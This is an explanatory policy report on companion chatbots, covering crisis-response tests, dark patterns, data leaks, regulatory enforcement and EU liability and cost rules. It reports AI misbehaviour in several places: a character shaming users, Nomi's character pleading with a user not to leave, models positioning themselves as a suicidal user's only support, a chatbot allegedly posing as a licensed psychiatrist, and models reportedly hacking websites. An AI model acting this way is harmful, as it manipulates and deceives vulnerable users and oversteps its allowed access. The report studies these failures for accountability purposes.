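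At the ideation stage, the Bully Cheerleader shamed the user an average of 4.6 times per conversation, while the Best Friend almost never did. Given its name, the character was doing roughly what its creator intended, so Character.AI's policy appears to permit this harm. If the company's rules do forbid such characters, it failed to enforce them.

### How reliable are the scores?

The simulated users kept talking for 20 turns, whereas a real person might leave after one cold reply. They also spoke like Singaporeans, sometimes in Singlish, a local form of English that products trained mainly for Americans may misread.

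The judge is a second weakness. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's verdicts on the conversations. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps between the two stages. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions afterwards. They also warn that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit talk of a plan, which could explain part of the increase.

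Using an OpenAI model to judge an OpenAI product is also awkward, although Claude Sonnet 5, from a competitor, scored better than GPT-5.5. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the difference between averages of one and 15 harmful behaviours. They matter much more for close comparisons, such as the one between the Best Friend and the Bully Cheerleader.

The companion average also covers only two companies. Three of the four configurations came from Character.AI, and the researchers picked one of those because it was hostile. The hundreds of smaller companion apps could be better or worse.

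### When the user refuses help

Most crisis rules concern the first referral to outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user refuses it. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026 with 17 models from eight companies. In each conversation, the scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every offer of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

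Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. The researchers tested the models directly, without an operator's system prompt, so the result is weak evidence about whether any app complies with California's law. A firm like Natter can still use it as a baseline for comparing its app with the bare model.

The models behaved very differently after the first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending outside help after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five comparisons between two versions of a model, the newer version stopped sooner, which is another reason to repeat crisis tests after a change of model.

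Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating a phone number ten times may only annoy someone who has already refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help.

Suicide prevention courses teach people to ask what stops someone from seeking help. Both approaches left this out, and only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included this question. The models that stopped referring users to outside help soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

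Most states' referral rules permit this harm, because a chatbot can satisfy them with its first reply and then accept the role of the user's only confidant.

### From bad replies to injured people

Neither study measured harm to anyone. If Natter performed as badly as Replika did in MIRROR-Eval, and each of its 30 suicidal users had one such conversation a week, the firm could expect about 23 high-intensity conversations a week. It couldn't use that number to estimate injuries or deaths, because some users would close the app or call a friend, some might be worse off because of what Natter said, and some might have been just as ill without it.

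To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow people who use the app over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it or who use a safer version. They can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot known to respond badly. They could instead compare users before and after an app improves its crisis response, if the operator shared its data and the users consented.

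The tests could also understate the harm, because twenty turns are too few to show what happens to someone who talks to the same character every night for a year. The companion apps also did some things that may help people, such as listening without judgement. MIRROR-Eval recorded these but could not weigh them against the harm.

### Do operators publish their protocols and check ages?

Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether operators follow the crisis rules that already apply to them. California's SB 243 requires operators to publish their crisis protocols, so an outsider could at least check for a web page. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* has no such requirement, so an outsider would have to test the app.

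Auditing companion apps in both states would not be expensive. Researchers could list the apps sold in each state, look for each operator's California protocol, and send each app a few clear and a few indirect statements about suicide from an in-state account. They could tell within minutes if an operator had published no protocol.

The nearest evidence predates California's SB 243. HealthDay's *companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) reports on a study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues of 25 chatbots, 15 of them companion platforms. All the general assistants had content policies on self-harm, but only 46.7% of the companion platforms did. Some of the eight companion platforms without a policy may have written one since the law took effect.

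Nine of the 25 chatbots verified users' ages. The other 16 weren't necessarily breaking a chatbot law, because neither SB 243 nor the crisis section of New York's law requires operators to check ages. An app that bars children in its terms but doesn't check users' ages hasn't implemented its own policy, while one that admits everyone without asking their age has a policy that permits the harm. California's and New York's new age rules don't apply until 2027, so nobody can yet test whether operators follow them.

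### Dark patterns in five companion apps

A dark pattern is an interface that manipulates what users know or can choose in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user, even if the designer did not intend it. A familiar example is a large, bright "Subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining.

Rauh and colleagues, whose team is mostly at Trinity College Dublin, looked for such patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded a walk-through of each app in three rounds:

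1. A researcher opened a new account and created a character.
2. The researcher explored everything available without paying, including the settings, the games and a few chats.
3. The researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. The team also recorded how each app behaved after 4 and 25 hours without use.

One person followed a script each time to treat the apps similarly. For the second and third rounds, two researchers independently marked up the recordings of each app, then met to compare notes.

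The researchers counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 manipulated information, 100 manipulated choices and 89 fit neither of these preset categories. The last group is the least certain because the researchers disagreed about 12% of it, twice their average rate.

| App | Missing, unclear or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 |
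| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 |

This table can't be used to rank the apps by how much they harm users. Researchers have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a small close button counts the same as a false claim about what a subscription includes. The walk-through covers only a new user's first days in November 2025, so it doesn't show what happens after months of use or how people respond to the designs.

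Many of the patterns concern money. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tried to read them. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page. Other patterns keep people in the app. Linky gives users in-app currency for switching on notifications, and to turn off the suggestive ones, users must find at least four settings on two screens. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character pleaded with them to stay.

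In nearly all of these cases, the policy itself permits the harm, because the apps were working as their makers designed them. A safety test for malfunctions would miss most of it. Some of the advertising belongs to the second gap because it promised features the makers hadn't built. Three apps made misleading claims about their characters' abilities, such as "infinite" memory.

Rauh and colleagues also read the apps' privacy policies:

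- Linky and Nomi left out information about users' rights that the GDPR requires, which puts them in the first gap. Both also said they could use data for "any purpose", a policy that permits the harm.
- HiWaifu was unclear about whether it shares users' messages with other companies.
- Paradot was unclear about how far users can control tracking.
- Neither HiWaifu nor Paradot explained its legal basis for these activities or how users could object. These omissions also belong to the first gap.

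The policies were ambiguous about whether the companies could train models on users' conversations. Users would want to know this before deciding whether to tell Replika about their depression or Linky about a fantasy.

### Private chats in open databases

A privacy policy can promise security that the operator never built. Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, lets people talk to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security researcher found that its publisher, Codeway, had left the app's database easy for outsiders to access. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He checked this on a sample of about 60,000 users and over a million messages, in which some users had asked about suicide.

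The app's website advertised security measures and GDPR compliance, according to DCOD's *Fuite massive* (2026), a Swiss report on the same exposure. This is the clearest example of a firm failing to implement its stated policy. The model suppliers' security did not protect the conversations, because Codeway stored them itself. The researcher also found a similar fault in more than half of the iOS apps he examined, so the mistake is probably common among firms that use another company's model and store the chats themselves.

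At least two other exposures fit the same gap, since the operators hadn't built basic protection for their users' data:

- In October 2025, the companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposed 43 million messages and 600,000 photos, according to Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears*.
- 302.ai, a service that offers access to many models, left a database open that held more than 18 million files, including chat records, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, reports.

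Strangers could read the chats in an open database, but that doesn't prove that anyone except the researchers did, or that anyone used them for blackmail. But users can't take back what they wrote, and the operator may never find out who copied it.

Weaknesses in an app's code are less conclusive evidence. Oversecured, an app security vendor, scanned 17 popular Android companion and roleplay apps and found that ten had flaws that could lead an attacker to users' conversations. One app contained its operator's access keys for OpenAI and Google's cloud service, which anyone who took the app apart could find. Biometric Update's account describes what an attacker could do with such flaws, which is reason to fix them but isn't evidence of a leak. Natter's firm could search its own app for stored keys in an afternoon.

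### Large companies and the White House commitments

Large AI companies have made more formal promises than the makers of most companion apps, and researchers have tried to score how well they kept them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and publish reports on their limits.

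In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. A company scored one point on a question if the researchers found enough evidence, and zero if they didn't. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside tests.

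OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). The average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its low score.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score zero for that protection, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A zero therefore can't be assigned to any one of the four gaps, because the company may have no policy, may not have followed its policy, or may not have published the evidence.

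A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produced either.

The scores also don't show whether companies that disclose more make safer chatbots. Three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had products in MIRROR-Eval. They scored between 76.7% and 83.3% for their commitments, but their products' share of high-intensity conversations ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, and the makers of Grok, Character.AI and Replika never signed.

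Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. A commitment to "protect children" does not specify any, so two honest researchers can disagree about whether a company has kept it. Natter's rule about goodbyes is easier to check, because a customer with the same test messages could repeat the count.

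## What happens to firms that fall short?

Natter's promise never to pressure its users is voluntary, but the firm could still face legal action for breaking it. Users can also sue over injuries that the firm never promised to prevent.

| Route | Who starts it | What they need to show | What the firm may face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | Orders, refunds, bans, sometimes penalties |
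| Data-protection law | A privacy regulator | A breach of the rules, even if nobody was hurt | Fines, orders, a block on the app |
| Chatbot laws | A state or, under some laws, an injured user | A breach of a specific duty | Penalties or damages |
| Injury lawsuit | A user or a family | Usually a defect or carelessness that caused harm | Damages |
| Removal from sale | A supplier, an app store or a safety authority | A breach of terms, or a danger | Loss of the model or the market |

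### When a promise becomes enforceable

US law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to lie. A firm also needs evidence for a factual claim before publishing it.

"Natter cares about you" is probably too vague to count, but "Natter never pressures you to keep chatting" describes what the product does, and a lonely person might choose Natter because of it. If the founder left that sentence on the website after the app failed 14 of 100 test goodbyes, the firm's records would show that she had reason to know it was false.

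The closest FTC case is against NGL, an anonymous messaging app for teenagers. NGL told parents that "world class AI content moderation" filtered out bullying. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the moderation often failed and let through messages such as "You're ugly". NGL and its two founders agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a permanent ban on offering anonymous messaging apps to under-18s. According to Perkins Coie, the order also forbids them to misrepresent how much bullying their AI removes.

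Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The $5 million also covered other charges, including fake messages, unclear subscription fees and misuse of children's data, so nobody can say how much of it was for the safety claim. The FTC usually can't fine a firm for a first deceptive claim with no other violation. It can get an order, and a firm that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

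The FTC has since become more reluctant to act against AI products themselves. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agency that does less about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service that they allegedly didn't provide as advertised.

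A companion app may run a greater legal risk under federal law by advertising a crisis detector that doesn't work than by having no detector. That gives firms a reason to promise less. California law limits this tactic by requiring operators to publish a crisis protocol, which could itself be deceptive if it describes a feature the app lacks.

### The FTC's chatbot inquiries

In one of its two current inquiries, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, from Law Street Media, lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies test for harm and what evidence they have for their safety claims, according to Mondaq.

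The FTC's study doesn't accuse the companies of anything. The report was still "forthcoming" in June 2026, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it could inform both new laws and the agency's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Ferguson said the FTC had picked only a few firms so that the report wouldn't be out of date when it came out. Of the seven, only Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, is mainly a companion app company.

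In a second inquiry, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, after several incidents in which their models hacked into websites, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish that either company broke the law.

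The FTC is unlikely to examine many small operators. In April 2026 it had two commissioners instead of five, and Ferguson told senators that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). States are filling part of the gap. In mid-October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

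### Replika in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began looking at Replika after reading press reports. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the app's San Francisco maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka added an age check and made other changes.

The final decision came more than two years after the block. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that, on the day of the block:

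- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, including the development of its model.
- The privacy policy was only in English, gave no storage periods and could mislead users about transfers of their data to the US.
- Replika had no age check, although Luka said the app was for adults. Sign-up asked only for a name, email address and gender, and the app didn't block users who said they were children.

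The Garante rejected a charge about children's consent because Luka didn't offer the service to children, even though they could easily sign up. Luka filed no defence to the main charges.

The Garante fined Luka Inc €5 million, according to the regulator's press release, *AI*, which lists an appeal as pending. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* ranks the fine 74th among 3,051 GDPR fines.

Luka did change the product, but the Garante's technicians found holes in most of the changes.

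| What Luka introduced | What the Garante found in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| An age check at sign-up | Children who had lied could later enter their real birth date and keep the account |
| A 24-hour wait after a failed check | A private browser window and another email address got round it |
| Language analysis to spot children | It reacted only when users said outright that they were under 18, and then asked them to confirm they were over 18 |
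| A way to flag inappropriate replies | It existed, but the Garante couldn't tell what happened to the reports |
| A new privacy policy | It gave the legal bases and the age limit, but still only in English and without storage periods |

Luka also said it had stopped offering sexual conversations to new users and would remove them from the Italian version. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining faults.

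The block seems to have had more effect than the fine, because Luka added Replika's age check only after losing access to Italian users. The decision concerned data and age checks, so complying with it wouldn't necessarily make Replika safer for an adult in crisis. A year later, the app still did badly in MIRROR-Eval.

### What has anyone proved against Character.AI?

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company did not offer him help or alert his parents when he told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026).

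In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling mattered for later cases, but it didn't establish that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, because a judge at such an early stage assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim.

Instead of going to trial, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies haven't said what they will pay. In October, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*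 still described the settlements with five families as preliminary.

States then brought their own cases. On 8 January, Kentucky filed the first chatbot-harm lawsuit by any state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Both states' claims also remain allegations.

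New York's attorney general has somewhat stronger evidence. Ryan reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that her staff used accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. Character.AI disputes the attorney general's description of its safety practices, and no court has examined the tests.

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 without a judgment against it. The Kentucky Attorney General complains that under-18s could still use other features, including one for romantic stories. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but the company was also facing regulators and California's new law.

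### Injury claims in the EU and California

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update can bring an existing app under the new rules. Each member state must write the directive into its own law.

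A claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the firm was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as loss of property or personal data files. A user who becomes depressed because of Natter could therefore have a claim, but regretting the hours spent on it would not be enough.

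Proving a defect inside a language model is hard, so the court must presume one if:

- the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

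If a family asked for the records of the slang failures in Natter's incident log and the court ordered the firm to produce them, withholding them could trigger the first presumption and help the family's case. The second presumption would help less, because EU law sets few safety rules for companion apps. Breaking the duty to say that Natter is an AI, for example, wouldn't obviously count in a case about suicide. The second presumption could matter more for the maker of a high-risk talking toy, which will have to follow many more rules.

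Operators may also argue that a chatbot's reply is information and not part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Krone* that wrong health advice in a newspaper column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The courts have yet to decide whether to treat chatbots the same way. There seems to be good reason not to, because a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas an app's software generates the reply, and handling such conversations is part of the app's purpose.

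California's SB 243 lets users sue without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

| | SB 243 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A breach of SB 243 that injured them | A defect that caused damage |
| Compensation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual loss, with no minimum |
| Court order to change the product | Available | Not part of the directive |
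| Legal fees | The claimant can recover reasonable fees | National rules apply |
| Possible defendants | The operator | The app's maker, the maker of a defective component and, in some cases, an importer or other EU business |

A claim under SB 243 is strongest against an operator that skipped a duty, such as one with no crisis protocol. The claim would be harder to win if Natter followed its protocol but the character was still cruel to a suicidal user. The user's family could still sue under ordinary injury law, as Garcia did. Under the EU directive, the court would ask whether the app was as safe as people could expect, regardless of its protocol.

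The directive may also let a family sue the model supplier if the model was a defective component. The supplier would probably blame the operator's system prompt, which gives Natter another reason to keep its change log and test results.

### Would a small operator expect to be caught?

Very few small operators have faced public action. The main companion-app firms to face it, Luka and Character.AI, are among the best known. South Korea's privacy regulator also fined Scatter Lab, the start-up behind the chatbot Lee Luda, about 103 million won in 2021 for misusing people's messages. By mid-2025, 337 companion apps were active, so even 30 such cases would have involved fewer than one app in ten.

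Regulators tend to find firms that other people have already noticed. Press reports led the Garante to Replika, a school official had complained to NGL about its app, and a consumer group exposed the Kumma bear. An obscure app can harm its users for years without anyone writing about it. Test accounts are a better way to find such apps, and they require few staff. One investigator working full-time could repeat New York's 50-hour test on about 30 apps a year.

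Large fines also deter small firms less than one might expect, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 1% chance each year of a €5 million fine. If it could pay in full, the expected cost would be €50,000 a year. But if it owns only €200,000, its expected loss is €2,000 a year, which may be less than it would spend on a clinician and a proper round of tests. The AI Act also sets lower maximum fines for small firms.

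The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about what they could earn. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company's operators had to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026).

Penalties are harder to escape when they apply to individuals as well as companies. NGL's founders were defendants alongside their company, so the ban would still apply to them if they closed it. A small firm probably fears losing access to its AI model, as FoloToy did, or being removed from an app store more than it fears a fine, but suppliers and stores also depend on somebody noticing the problem.

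Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies and make them publish results from testing their products' safety for minors. A duty of care would cover firms that make no promises, which deception law mostly does not. Published results would help outsiders find unsafe products before a child is hurt. But a careless firm might publish nothing, so regulators would still have to look for such firms.

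### Firms abroad and firms that go bankrupt

A firm can be subject to a country's law without having an office there. Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator responsible for the case, but it gave no company name or documents. Luka had also written in a letter that it was blocking access from Italy, and the Garante concluded from this that it had been serving Italians. Without an EU establishment, a firm can face a separate case from each national regulator.

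Collecting fines abroad is harder, since US courts traditionally refuse to enforce those imposed by other countries. A regulator's main power over a foreign app is to shut it out of the market, which matters less to a developer who can return under a new name. A family can use the EU directive to sue the importer of a toy, but a downloaded app may have no importer.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company hopes to resolve all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy process. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private lawsuits, and people with claims then compete with other creditors for the firm's remaining assets. Garcia and other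 families had also sued Google, which can afford to pay, but most small operators have no partner with that much money.

The assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy include conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Character.AI said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but that it could disclose chats as part of a sale of the company. Forty-two attorneys general have asked the court to reject the sale, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

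Russ (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* that the opening bid was $10 million and that its backer turned out to be an affiliate of the private equity firm Octave. By 3 December, Character.AI was seeking approval for two sales worth $44.7 million in total. The states and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked that day for a week's delay, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

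The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the responsible firm is insolvent or no longer exists.

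## Should small companies face lighter duties?

Small firms already face less risk of enforcement than large ones, so lawmakers need a good reason to also give them lighter duties. Supporters of lighter duties argue that much safety work costs the same whatever a firm's size, so it burdens small firms more and protects large ones from competition. They add that small firms reach fewer people, so the public would lose little protection.

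### The case for relief

The claim that costs weigh more heavily on small companies is largely true. If a thorough round of crisis tests cost €20,000, that would be €1 for each of Natter's 20,000 users, but a tenth of a cent per user for an app with 20 million. Small buyers can also pay more per hour for outside help. In its price list for AI Act assessments, the certification body BSI (2025) charges €2,720 for five hours of support (€544 an hour) and €9,630 for 20 hours (about €482 an hour).

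*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) points out that large companies have staff who keep track of new laws, while SMEs more often have to pay for advice. But it notes that a small firm's product may be simpler and so cheaper to check.

The claim about competition is weaker, because lighter duties help small firms compete only if their large rivals don't get them too. Renda and colleagues expected the cost of setting up a quality management system to deter some newcomers from high-risk AI and to affect established firms less. But the Jacques Delors Centre, a European think tank, warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies in markets they dominate.

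A small firm can reach a huge audience by renting a model and distributing its product through an app store. Suppose a hypothetical companion app, Murmur, had 30 staff and 20 million weekly users. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 30,000 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning each week, compared with 30 at Natter.

### The case against

A cruel reply hurts a suicidal user just as badly whether the company has five employees or 5,000. Users also can't see how many people work there, so they can't adjust what they confide.

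Companies with more users also need more testing. After passing all 300 crisis tests, Natter could still mishandle up to about 16 crises a year. With the same result, Murmur could mishandle up to about 15,600. An exemption for firms with few staff would excuse Murmur from the extra tests it most needs.

Exemptions may also attract risky products to the firms that qualify. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies comply with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one example, Chrysler designed a vehicle to count as a light truck under environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a truck again.

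A large company could similarly leave a risky companion app to a small independent partner. Setting up a subsidiary would help it less, because the EU's SME definition generally counts the staff of linked companies too. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act so far, so this objection rests mostly on evidence from other industries.

Lighter duties could even hurt the small companies they are meant to help. The European Commission argued in the summary of its original assessment of the Act that SMEs gain more than large companies from general trust in AI, because large companies can rely on their brands. For example, a parent who knows that small companies' apps skip safety checks has a reason to choose an app from a well-known brand.

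### Where the 17% comes from

The common claim that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from a study that Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission before it proposed the Act. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create, estimated how long each would take, and added the cost of extra staff, data and security tests.

| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost for one product |
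|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Providing information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

They then divided the total by €170,000, the assumed cost of developing an average AI product, and got 17%. This figure therefore compares a yearly cost with a one-off cost, and it depends heavily on how much the product cost to develop. The same work would come to 59% of the development cost of a €50,000 product and under 2% for a €1.7 million one.

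Several other assumptions matter:

- The firm does none of this work already. Allowing for existing practice and for learning over time, Renda and colleagues cut their estimate for 2025 by about 36%, which would bring the total to roughly €18,700.
- An hour of work costs €32. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) reported industry complaints that this was too low. Doubling it, for the extra staff as well, would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31%.
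- The firm pays no outside lawyers or consultants, which is unrealistic for many small firms.
- The product is high-risk. The 17% was never an estimate for all AI, and it doesn't apply to Natter or Murmur.

The European Commission's own estimates were lower. According to a summary table published with an opinion of its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, it expected each application to incur €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance costs, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs and €3,000 to €7,500 in verification costs, for a first-year total of €14,000 to €22,500. The board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave this one a negative opinion.

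### Where the €400,000 comes from

The larger figure appeared later in 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller claimed that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits, for one high-risk product.

Mueller was working from a study by Renda and colleagues, who estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, suggested in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably added the €330,000 to the €71,400, for a total of €401,400.

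The €400,000 is therefore a first-year worst case for a firm that starts with no such system. The firm could reuse most of it for a second product. CEPS also objected to the €31 billion total, which seems to apply the 17% to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff replied that this would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. Mueller has the better argument for small firms, since Renda and colleagues thought SMEs were less likely to have one. But Renda and colleagues also reported an expert's estimate of €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees, far below €400,000. A ten-person company making a grading tutor might pay even less, although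 nobody seems to have estimated that cost properly.

Yew and colleagues still cite both figures as upper estimates. ACT (2026), the app makers' association, says Commission impact assessments estimated the cost of one high-risk product at hundreds of thousands of euros. That is much closer to the figures in the study the Commission paid for than to the Commission's own estimates.

### Are there better estimates now?

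The consultancy Intellera (2022) modelled the costs for an SME using different methods. According to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, scaling costs to the value of the AI market gave about €4 million. Adding up the costs of software development and compliance work gave €301,200, or €229,444 if the firm used publicly funded advice and testing centres. The estimate is a poor basis for policy because it changes more than tenfold with the method, and the lower figures also include development costs.

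The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, mostly reuses the 2021 estimates but adds that a lack of technical standards could raise costs by about 34%. That average comes from a survey in which 40% of respondents couldn't give a figure.

Nobody can measure the real cost yet, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. For an app like Natter, Singapore's assurance pilot is a more useful guide than any of these studies. Many of its tests took 50 to 100 hours. At an assumed €60 an hour, each round would cost €3,000 to €6,000, excluding a clinician's fee.

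### What relief does the AI Act give?

The Act gives SMEs four main kinds of relief, and in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus extended them to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap must meet the limit on staff and have either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

- **Documentation:** they may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.
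- **Quality management:** the system can be proportionate to the firm's size.
- **Fines:** the maximum is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Larger firms face the higher of the two.
- **Sandboxes:** they get priority access.

On paper, the biggest difference is the limit on fines. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and small companies face the lower of the two. If Natter had a turnover of €400,000, its limit would be €28,000. Murmur's would be €1.4 million on a turnover of €20 million. Natter could never have paid €35 million, so the public loses little from its lower limit. The lower limit matters more for Murmur, which might earn more than €1.4 million from a harmful design.

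The paperwork relief doesn't help either app, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The savings are also small for firms that qualify. The Commission expected simplified documents to save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per high-risk system. It estimated that 1,250 firms would benefit, saving a total of €2.5 million a year.

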